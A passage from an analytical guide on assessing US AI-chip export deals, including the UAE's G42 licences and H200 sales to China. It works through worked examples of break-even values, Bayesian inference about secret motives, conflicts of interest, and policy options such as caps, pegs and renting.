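In the earlier example with 500,000 chips, the best alternative without electricity reform was to send the UAE only the chips that lacked power in the United States. Compared with that option, the full deal moves 60,000 working chips a year from American companies to G42. Suppose each chip is worth $10,000 a year more to the United States when an American company has it than when G42 does. For the full deal to match that alternative, its unstated benefits would have to be worth 60,000 × $10,000 = $600 million a year.

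Military cooperation could plausibly be worth that much, and the July 2026 rule cites Emirati help in the war against Iran. But a benefit counts only if it depends on the larger deal. If the UAE would have helped against Iran anyway, or in return for the smaller number of chips, its help fills none of the gap.

The gap can be much larger for sales to China. Suppose Chinese companies buy a million H200s, each chip does $10,000 of harm to American interests, and American buyers would have paid the same price for all of them. The sale then adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue, so the break-even value is $10 billion.

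Officials might hope that the sale makes China less likely to cut off rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. If a cut-off would cost the United States $30 billion and the sale lowers the chance of one from 50% to 30%, this benefit is worth 0.2 × $30 billion = $6 billion, which leaves $4 billion unexplained. All these figures are invented, but anyone who defends the sale on such grounds must estimate how much it changed China's behaviour to do this calculation.

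### What would have to be true

Another approach is to list the conditions under which a deal would make sense and then check whether they hold. Zvi Mowshowitz did this for the Gulf agreements, listing four conditions, all of which had to hold. He wrote in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* that the H200 sale would be "non-terrible" if China refused the chips or if the chips contained a secret backdoor.

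Whether a conclusion requires all of its conditions to be true or only one of them affects how likely it is. If four independent conditions each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If two independent conditions each have only a 10% chance, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

China kept out most of the H200s. American officials may have expected this, since Beijing had already told companies not to buy the H20. They may have seen the offer as a gesture in trade talks that gave up little. The administration's new tariff to collect a share of the sales is evidence against this, because designing it would have been a lot of trouble for very little money if officials expected Beijing to refuse.

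Mowshowitz had no evidence of a backdoor. An intelligence agency that had one would presumably want the chips in Chinese military laboratories, but the State Department asked for confirmation that the military would not use them. The State Department might not have known about a backdoor, or its request might have been cover. Public evidence cannot rule out a backdoor, but it does not support the claim that one exists.

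### What the government's share of sales reveals

The terms officials accept are a clue to what they care about. The US government asked for 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales and 25% from H200 sales. At the earlier prices of $11,500 and $30,000, it would get $1,725 for each H20 and $7,500 for each H200. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), but the government's share per chip is only 4.3 times as large.

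If the payments were meant to compensate for the security risk, they should have risen at least in proportion to the chips' power, unless officials thought the extra power did little harm. The terms look more like those of a government that wanted revenue and picked round numbers.

A deal's terms also reflect bargaining power, so they are weaker evidence of what a government wanted when the other side could refuse. Washington obtained large investment pledges from the Gulf but announced no limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI. It may not have cared much about such limits, or it may have asked for them and been refused. It may also have obtained them in secret, in which case we would expect Gulf funds to stop making new investments in Chinese AI companies.

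The revenue shares may be illegal. The US Constitution forbids the federal government from taxing exports, and a 2018 law forbids BIS from charging fees for export licences. The Congressional Research Service says both provisions may be relevant, depending on the facts. The legal problem was more obvious with the 15% arrangement, because the government approved the exports on condition that it received part of the proceeds.

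For the H200, the administration used a tariff, which it collects when the chips enter the United States for testing. The President imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security.

The tariff is formally a tax on imports, but it exempts chips that stay in the country for American use, so in practice it falls on chips that are re-exported. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, wrote in a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that it "appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system".

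The administration can answer that the stop in the United States has a security purpose, because it lets officials test the chips and refuse the export. An assessor can discount the revenue for the risk that courts order a refund. If that risk is 40%, the $0.6 billion from one quarter's sales has an expected value of $0.36 billion.

A revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Even if nobody in the administration gains personally, officials who say that a sale is safe work for a government that earns money from it.

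### Chips as a bargaining chip in trade talks

The US government has openly traded export controls for Chinese concessions at least once. In October 2025, China announced licence requirements for rare earths and other industrial materials, and exports of magnets to the United States and its allies slowed sharply. The following month, BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms in return for China pausing its new controls.

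The pattern of new restrictions suggests a wider truce. BIS added 65 Chinese entities to its main list of restricted companies in March and September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it then added no Chinese firms for about a year, while the administration held back some controls to help reach a trade deal. The list didn't grow again until the Megaspeed scandal in November 2026.

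The link between these talks and the H200 is less certain. President Trump announced the sale a month after the suspension and said he had told Xi Jinping about it, who "responded positively". In the announcement, he mentioned American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, but no Chinese concession. Chris McGuire, the CFR expert who thinks the sale ended the 2022 policy, said the United States got nothing in exchange.

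If H200 sales were part of what the US offered in exchange for rare earths, China doesn't seem to have delivered fully. It reportedly continued to slow exports of the restricted materials before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. American officials could still argue that China would have exported even less without the H200 sales.

Bargaining also has a drawback that is missed when each deal is judged separately. If restricting magnets gets China better chips once, China will probably try it again. Some former US officials have also pointed out that trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue appears to contradict past American practice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

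A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested a different strategic reason, that trade gives both countries an incentive to stay at peace. China would have more to lose from a war over Taiwan if its companies depended on chips that TSMC makes there. This is a serious argument for trade in general, but Beijing let in so few H200s that they can't have changed its incentives much.

### How much silence tells

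If nobody has found a good secret reason for a deal, that is some evidence that there isn't one. The evidence is stronger the more often such a reason would leave signs.

Suppose an assessor starts by thinking there is a 30% chance of a good secret reason. If there is one, it would leave some public sign 60% of the time, and if there isn't, no sign will appear. The chance of a good reason, given that nobody has found a sign, is

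(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 15%

How much silence counts against a hidden reason depends on the type of secret. To use invented figures, if a reason has a 30% chance of being real but would leave a sign only 10% of the time, as an intelligence operation might, finding no sign lowers the chance only to 28%. Silence is stronger evidence against a Chinese promise to buy American goods, because an administration that likes to publicise its deals would almost certainly have announced it.

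What companies leave out can also be informative. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported more than $23 billion of sales to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, 18% of its revenue, and said that the products almost always went elsewhere. Later in 2025 it began reporting revenue by where customers had their headquarters, and its revenue table no longer listed Singapore.

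The change came a few months after Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, according to a December letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The senators who signed it want to know whether Nvidia misled regulators. Nvidia says the new method better represents where its revenue comes from. That is a reasonable defence, because billing addresses in Singapore didn't show who used the chips or where.

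An assessor might guess that companies with something to hide make such a change three times as often as other companies. The change would then triple the odds that Nvidia had something to hide. Someone who started at 20% (odds of one to four) should move to about 43% (odds of three to four). That would justify asking for the old figures, but it is far from proof.

### What the decision process reveals

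Outsiders can't see classified information, but they can watch how people with access to it behave. If a secret reason were convincing, officials in other departments and legislators with security clearances should be less worried about the policy than the public is.

That has not happened with the H200. Besides the State Department's questions, the government was poorly coordinated on the day of Trump's announcement. Shortly before it, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in a smuggling case and described the H100 and H200 as chips whose export to China was "strictly prohibited". This suggests that only a small group knew of the decision in advance, although prosecutors may have kept to their own timetable.

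Members of the President's own party were also dissatisfied. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's records of applications for licences to export chips to China. The records showed that BIS had approved sales to companies that the US government ties to the Chinese military, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In this case, confidentiality had hidden an embarrassing fact about the policy rather than a good reason for it.

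The Commerce Secretary's reluctance to testify is weaker evidence. Howard Lutnick had agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, but on 1 December the Republican senator John Kennedy said that Lutnick had backed out (Hanson, 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). The White House said the next day that he would testify (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee*). The committee then authorised a subpoena in case he fails to appear on 17 December (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

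Kennedy spoke of "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that the Commerce Department was not enforcing the controls. Hanson notes that Kennedy gave no specific evidence that the department knowingly let chips reach China. Officials avoid hearings for many reasons, including not wanting to defend mistakes in public.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November rule on remote access. This suggests a dispute within the government, and makes it harder to believe that BIS's earlier restraint followed a secret plan that everyone supported.

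### The Emirati stake in the President's family business

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. An investor backed by Emirati royalty reportedly paid $500 million for 49% of it, and the US government later approved chip exports to the UAE, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Reports link the investor to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42.

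Democrats allege that the two are connected. The House Oversight Democrats' staff report *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) accuses the President of accepting "digital kickbacks" from foreign interests. In June 2026, Senate Democrats said the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after its investment, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026). Trump said in November that he knew "nothing" about the company, according to *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026) from Basis Desk, a news site that uses AI to write its articles.

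The order of events doesn't show that the investment influenced the approvals. Comparing the UAE with a similar country is a better test. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain received a licence for the same number of chips as G42, on the same day, although the reported stake was Emirati. This weakens the case that the stake led to G42's licence, but only somewhat, because the Trump family also has business interests in Saudi Arabia.

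The US began treating the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently in July 2026, when BIS exempted G42 from licence requirements and did nothing comparable for Humain. Either the stake or the UAE's part in the war could explain the difference. Records of who proposed the rule, and when, would help to tell these explanations apart.

A conflict of interest matters even if nobody proves that it changed a decision, because it affects how far outsiders should trust the officials. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of a good secret reason. Disinterested officials would approve the deal 90% of the time if the reason exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Their approval raises the chance to

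(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

Officials who would gain personally might approve 90% of the time in either case. Outsiders then learn nothing from their approval, and the chance stays at 30%. The conflict of interest doesn't change how many chips the UAE gets or how many might leak, so it should not affect those parts of an assessment.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and testimony

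In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials saw Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the target of a Chinese spy plot. Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) recounts that he stepped down on 12 November and returned on 23 November.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO only days after rejecting his offer to return. President Trump took credit for the reversal, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia said that the board had received input from "senior levels" of the government and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. An investigation by its independent directors continues.

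Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The table separates what he and others have confirmed from what remains in dispute.

| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers take Nvidia chips to China | Huang now says he believes this |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials reportedly think so; Huang says he did not believe it when he knew her |
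| She obtained confidential information from him | Huang denies it |
| Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers | Huang denies it, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia |
| The Commerce Department halted an inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened | The New York Times reported it, and Democrats are investigating |
| The White House wanted Huang reinstated | Trump says so |

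The exact wording of a denial matters. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. This leaves open whether Nvidia sold to customers it should have suspected. US rules require exporters to look into warning signs, so a company can break the rules without being certain that a buyer is a smuggler.

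Huang also disclosed at the hearing that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

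An unofficial transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) records Senator Ruben Gallego pointing out that spies influence their targets as well as collect information, and that Huang was lobbying Congress during the relationship. But Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain why Huang wanted to sell chips to China, so the relationship adds little to the explanation. It is a reason to give less weight to claims that rest on his word, such as his 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion, but it doesn't show that his arguments about Huawei are wrong.

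Wyden and Neal also allege that Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million to the President's priorities, such as the new White House ballroom, before the H200 approval. Nvidia kept about $1.8 billion from one quarter of licensed sales, before manufacturing costs. A $26 million donation would pay for itself if it raised the chance of earning that $1.8 billion by 1.4 percentage points. Nvidia therefore had a financial motive to donate, but so do most companies that lobby, and this doesn't show that the money changed the decision.

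Nvidia's shares rose only about 1.3% on news of the approval and soon lost half of that gain, according to Mowshowitz. Investors may have already expected the approval, or doubted that China would buy many chips.

The President reportedly learned of the relationship in autumn 2025, before he approved the H200, yet Huang says the government never warned him about Alice Huang. The public evidence fits both negligence by officials and a secret operation in which investigators wanted to keep watching a suspected spy without alerting anyone.

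### Does diplomacy need secrecy?

Mowshowitz, a critic of both deals, accepts that governments often have to negotiate in private. For example, a Gulf ruler might share intelligence on Iran only if the arrangement stays secret. If Washington had to publish every reason for a deal, it would lose some good deals.

Someone who assumes that officials have a secret reason for approving a sale could equally assume that they had one for refusing it. Secret information can also count against a deal, for example if intelligence agencies know that the buyer diverts chips. Outsiders should therefore give officials the benefit of the doubt only if there are grounds to think that the hidden information favours the deal.

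Officials can give outsiders grounds to believe there are good unstated reasons without disclosing them. They can brief legislators from both parties and let them say whether the reasons were convincing. They can also set a date for releasing the terms, or name a result that outsiders will be able to see, such as resumed magnet exports.

Hidden reasons will soon be more likely to come out, because Democrats take over the Senate's committees in January 2027 and have promised to investigate. If their inquiries had a 90% chance of uncovering any good reason that existed, and they found none, the 30% chance of a good reason in the earlier example would fall to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

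### Critics have interests too

David Sacks has questioned the motives of people who oppose the Gulf deals. In ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, Mowshowitz complains that Sacks all but accused them of being traitors who secretly want to slow technology down. It is fair to ask what critics stand to gain, whatever one thinks of Sacks's tone.

American AI companies benefit from controls that leave more chips for them and fewer for their Chinese rivals. Democrats benefit from a scandal in a Republican administration. IFP, whose modelling supports strict controls, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on the dangers of AI. Supporters of the deals have backers too, and the Middle East Institute's donors include Gulf governments.

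People are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares and opposes the sales that would help the company. The Republican senators who attacked Huang risked annoying a President who had just helped him get his job back.

A source's interests matter most when readers can't check its claims, as with anonymous accounts of a private meeting. They matter much less for IFP's estimates of compute, because IFP published its inputs and anyone can redo the calculations. Redoing them revealed a misstated percentage and some inconsistent ranges, but the main results held.

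## Comparing the options and stating a verdict

Suppose a state-backed company in a country with close ties to both the United States and China asks to buy 200,000 B300s. At $40,000 each, they would cost $8 billion. The US government can refuse, approve the sale as proposed, approve it on tighter terms, or redirect the chips to an ally.

### One table for four options

The baseline here is refusal, so the other rows show changes compared with refusing. All the numbers are invented.

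| Option | Share of chips that leaks | B300s gained by China | Revenue | Alignment (−3 to +3) | Chips Washington can still withhold after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Sell | 5–40% | 5,000–80,000 | $0–8 billion | 0 to +1 | 0–50,000 |
| Sell with tighter terms | 1–12% | 1,000–24,000 | −$0.3 billion to $7.7 billion | 0 to +3 | 100,000–150,000 |
| Sell to an ally | 0–4% | 0–8,000 | $0–4 billion | 0 to +1 | 0–50,000 |

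The tighter terms require delivery in four quarterly batches and $0.3 billion of inspections, location checks and customer screening. China's net gain can be smaller than the number of chips that leak, because up to half of the leaked chips replace ones it would have smuggled from elsewhere. The ally pays less because it could already buy American chips freely. If Nvidia has chips left over, the ally has bought all it wanted at full price and will take more only at a discount.

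Alignment is the hardest column to fill in, and it helps to look for evidence outsiders can check. According to Lawfare, the UAE government's online services run on Tencent's cloud, so a move to an American provider would be a visible change. Ownership changes can be misleading. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, but they went to a new investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42. The sale therefore does not justify giving the UAE full marks for alignment.

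All three ranges in the revenue column depend on how full Nvidia's order book is, so that is the first thing to find out. The sales bring in extra revenue only if Nvidia can make more chips than other customers would buy. Because this condition is the same for all three, it makes no sense to compare the top of one range with the bottom of another.

An exporter may have to answer that question itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on the H200, requires applicants to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. A sale made on a false certification breaks the terms of the licence. If the certification is true, refusing the sale would not give American customers more chips, and the revenue is a real gain.

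### Three ways to choose

The table doesn't show which option is best, because nobody has yet said how many leaked chips a billion dollars is worth. If officials agreed on that, they could give each option a single score in each of three possible futures.

| Option | Safeguards hold (60% chance) | Some chips leak (30%) | Buyer sides with China (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
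| Sell | 12 | 2 | −25 | 5.3 |
| Sell with tighter terms | 7 | 4 | −10 | 4.4 |
| Sell to an ally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. For the plain sale, that is 0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 25 = 5.3, the highest of the four options.

Officials who want to avoid the worst case compare only the lowest score in each row. They choose to sell to the ally, because every other sale could end in a loss and refusing to sell never produces a gain.

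A third group looks for an option that does acceptably under most assumptions. If three points or more is acceptable, the tighter terms are acceptable in two futures with a combined chance of 90%. The plain sale is acceptable in only one future, and the other two options are acceptable in none.

So three careful officials can recommend three different options from the same scores. Each rule also has a weakness. Expected value depends on probabilities that are mostly guesses. If the chance that the buyer sides with China were 15% instead of 10%, and the chance that safeguards hold fell to 55%, the tighter terms would have the highest expected value. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but under it a single bad future can decide the result, however unlikely that future is. The third rule depends on where officials set the bar. If they set it at two points instead of three, the ally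 passes in every future and wins.

Expected value works well for small decisions that governments make often, because the mistakes average out, but a government may not get the chance to make up for a disaster in a single very large deal. For chip deals, it seems sensible to drop any option whose worst case is intolerable, choose the remaining option with the highest expected value, and then check whether a small change in the probabilities would alter the choice. If it would, the assessor should say that the options are too close to call.

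### Selling now or waiting

Those scores are based on a single decision, but officials can also delay deciding. As with the Gulf deals, a refusal is easier to reverse than an approval, because nobody can recall delivered chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan note in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

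Delays in export licensing can lose customers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the approvals came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had taken over the market. Beijing's import limits contributed heavily to that shift, so Washington's delay wasn't the only cause.

Suppose that selling now gains 10 points if the safeguards hold, which has a chance of 85%, and loses 30 if they fail:

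0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4

The government could instead wait a year to find out whether the safeguards work, and sell only if they do. The delay reduces the gain to 8, but the government avoids the loss:

0.85 × 8 = 6.8

Waiting is better by 2.8 points, even though selling now is a good bet. Selling now becomes better if the delay reduces the gain to less than 4 / 0.85, or about 4.7. If the gain after the delay is 8, selling now is better only if officials are at least 94% sure that the safeguards will hold.

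Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something. If it knows no more after a year and sells anyway, waiting is worth 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 30 = 2.3, less than selling now. If a year of checks would have a 50% chance of exposing bad safeguards, waiting is worth 6.8 − 0.5 × 4.5 = 4.55, slightly more than selling now.

A government that refuses now and plans to decide later will find it hard to learn how the buyer treats American chips, because it hasn't sent any. A trial batch can provide that information. If the government sells 10% of the chips now, watches what happens and sells the rest a year later if all is well, the expected value is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6.8, or about 6.5, which is nearly as good as waiting with perfect information. But a buyer who knows about the trial has a strong incentive to behave well until the last batch arrives, so good behavior in the first year is weaker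 evidence than it seems of how the buyer will act later.

### What one approval does to the next request

Approving one sale makes it harder for a government to refuse the next. Washington announced the H200 sale only four months after it approved the much weaker H20. Michael Horowitz, writing for CFR, expected that China might turn down the H200 and then ask for Blackwell chips.

An assessor can account for precedent by estimating how much a sale changes the chance of later approvals. Suppose a sale is worth 4 points by itself but raises the chance of a later Blackwell sale, worth −20 points, from 10% to 35%. The higher chance subtracts 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, so the first sale is worth −1 point overall.

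The strength of the precedent depends on how officials write the rule. The January rule has a fixed ceiling, with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The B30A has a TPP of about 30,000, so reviewers would still start from a presumption of denial. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the administration also planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Under that formula, China would qualify for better chips as Nvidia released better ones, without any new decision by officials.

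The agency that issues the licences also sets precedents. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, "case-by-case review" was less strict in practice than on paper, and an assessor should expect the next sale on similar terms to be reviewed the same way.

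### Retaliation and the response of allies

Refusing deals and adding controls can also provoke retaliation. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms in 2025, China responded with controls on rare earths. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites high US tariffs as another reason for China's response. China makes 93% of the world's magnets and can use that leverage again.

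The November 2026 rule on remote access was another test. The day after BIS announced it, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Eight days later, The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing had instead extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and Xi wanted calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

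So a threat of retaliation is poor evidence that retaliation will follow. But China may only have delayed retaliating, and an assessor who looked only at those eight days would probably underestimate the risk. A better estimate would cover at least the first few enforcement decisions and compare China's actions with what it would have done without the rule.

Allies and partners mostly object to controls that reach into their own territory. Rules on who may rent a data centre in Malaysia cost Malaysian companies money and give Washington a say over what they do at home. Morrison Foerster notes that partners and allies had already protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. Tan worries that such countries will turn to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers have few chips to export for now, but the market for data centre space in Southeast Asia is likely to grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world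 over the next five to seven years. The harm from annoying these countries may therefore come later than the benefit of the control.

An earlier paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that American companies would lose large foreign markets if Washington controlled too much, but that if it removed most controls outside China, smuggling would continue on a large scale and more of the industry would move abroad. The paper recommended keeping country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. That would remove some of the resentment, though any tier system still places some countries below others.

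### Pegging exports to the best Chinese chip

Several proposals would limit chip sales to China without banning them. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, suggested letting China buy chips only slightly better than the best it can make itself in commercial quantities. Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow chips that match the best widely available Chinese chip. Under either proposal, American companies could compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit when Nvidia improves its designs.

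The H200 would fail the test. By IFP's figures, it has 32% more total processing performance (TPP) and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which implies that the 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. The H20 has only a fifth of that TPP, but its bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second is a quarter higher. Even the H20 might therefore fail, because the limit in Moolenaar's letter would apply to both measures and to two others.

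It is also unclear which Chinese chip should set the limit on processing power. The 910C would set it at a TPP of 12,000, but that chip depends on foreign memory, so it may not count as one that China can make itself. Huawei's newer 950DT can use Chinese memory, but its TPP is only about 8,000, so using it would lower the limit.

A more basic problem is that a peg limits only the quality of each chip, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more. Moolenaar warns in his letter of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". Both proposals address this by combining the peg with a limit on quantity. Without that limit, a peg would mainly raise the price China pays for the same compute.

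### Capping the total

Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the January rule's cap, half of American shipments, could still allow as many as 2 million H200s. They would rather limit China's total compute, and suggest keeping an American advantage of about 8 or 9 to 1. Moolenaar would set the minimum ratio at 10 to 1 and stop sales whenever it falls below that.

These similar-sounding limits can allow very different numbers of chips. The table shows how many H200s China could buy before reaching each limit, using the earlier rough estimate that American companies will own the equivalent of 9.1 million B300s at the end of 2026.

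| Actual US advantage before the sale | H200s allowed at 10 to 1 | H200s allowed at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 570,000 | 1.4 million |
| 9 to 1 | 0 | 480,000 |
| 7.4 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the actual ratio in April 2026 was between 9 and 12 to 1. The calculation from IFP's figures gave 7.4 to 1 for the end of the year with smuggling. A limit of 8 to 1 allows either 1.4 million chips or none, depending on which estimate is right.

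The main weakness of a cap on total compute is that officials would have to know how many chips China owns, makes and smuggles. Public estimates of Huawei's output alone have differed fourfold. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce an annual estimate. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial work, and that one bad estimate would distort a year of licences.

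They still defend the cap, because officials can decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. A government that fears Chinese progress should use a high estimate of China's compute and sell less, while one more worried about lost sales should do the opposite. Releasing a smaller allowance each quarter would also keep a bad estimate from affecting a whole year of sales. Officials who choose a ban or unrestricted sales are still guessing about Chinese compute, but they don't write down their guess.

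### Renting instead of selling

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes that Chinese companies use American chips over a network without owning them. Like SemiAnalysis, RAND stresses that the provider can cut off access. It adds that American companies would earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chip and when a cloud company rents it out. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* makes a similar case for data centres in the United States.

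Rents can be high. Tan mentions that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, twice the price assumed here for buying a B300, though the rent also has to cover buildings, electricity and staff. But most of that money went to a Japanese company, and the second stream of revenue is American only if the provider is American too.

The government's real leverage comes from its power to cut off access in the middle of a contract, as the November rule may do. RAND also argues that every contract renewal is a chance to negotiate, while a buyer replaces its own chips only every three to four years. This argument looks weak because, according to Tan, Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved much of their compute for five to seven years, so they would renew those contracts less often than they would replace their own chips.

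The main objection, as with remote access, is that a developer keeps whatever it trained before the cut-off. Chinese companies may also refuse the safest version of the offer. Tan thinks they have probably preferred data centres in third countries because American intelligence agencies can collect more inside the United States. The chance to watch Chinese developers is part of the offer's appeal to Washington, but it would be less useful if only companies with nothing to hide signed up.

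Renting chips to a rival adds to its compute, but so does selling them, and the owner can cut off a rental later. Someone who would otherwise approve a sale should therefore usually prefer to rent out the same chips, but this gives someone who would refuse the sale no reason to rent. Supporters of renting should say whether they want it to replace sales or a ban.

Tan adds that if Washington cuts off rented compute early, it can't threaten to do so later, when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. The November rule has used up part of that threat. It applies starting at 200 B300s, while Tan had suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) look closely only at clusters big enough to train leading models. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to stop companies from getting around the existing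 limits on physical shipments. BIS still has some room to bargain because it has discretion over licences.

In 2026 these proposals would have made little difference to sales, because Beijing's own limits were tighter than most of them. A strict peg would have blocked Nvidia's H200 sales, estimated at 80,000 chips by October. The choice among them would matter much more if China opened its market.

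### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with an ideal ban | The baseline contains no smuggling | With IFP's figures, 3 million H200s would multiply China's new compute in 2026 by 5.7 if it had only its own chips, but by 2.8 if it also had smuggled ones |
| Counting pledges as investment | A round total with no sites or dates | Totals that include projects already under way |
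| Counting chips without their users | Columns for countries and owners, but none for customers | A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia |
| Changing the objective midway | The reason given at the start has no number at the end | A sale meant to win market share, which its supporters later defend because China bought so little |
| Counting approvals as deliveries | The source is a licence rather than a customs record or company accounts | In July 2026 very few H200s had reached China, despite the approvals |

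Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn about the projects already under way, Tan describes the case of INF Tech, and Quaggin reported the small deliveries.

The change of objective is the easiest of these mistakes to miss, because each half of the argument can be sound on its own. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on the H200, its announcement quoted Kessler as saying that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". By that standard, small sales are a disappointment. Someone who calls them a success because they did little harm has switched to another standard, under which refusing the sales would have done at least as well. Opponents can make the same mistake. If they object to a sale because it could help the Chinese armed forces, evidence that it improved a shopping assistant doesn't support their case.

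### A template for the verdict

A verdict that others can check needs only a few sentences:

> Compared with *the baseline*, *the option* would change *the outcome* by *a range* over *a period*. It is *better or worse* than *the best alternative* if *the main assumption* is true. *An observable event* would change this verdict, and *a source* should show by *a date* whether it has happened.

For the 200,000 chips, an assessor who cares about both revenue and the American lead might write:

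If smuggling from other countries stays the same, selling on tighter terms would give China 1,000 to 24,000 more B300s in the first year than refusing would. The effect on revenue, after the cost of inspections, would range from a $0.3 billion loss to a $7.7 billion gain. Selling on these terms is better than refusing if Nvidia has chips to spare. If other customers would buy them all, Washington should refuse, unless closer ties with the buyer are worth the leakage to China. The verdict would also change if more than 12% of the first batch were unaccounted for. The inspectors' first report, due before the second batch leaves, should show whether that is the case.
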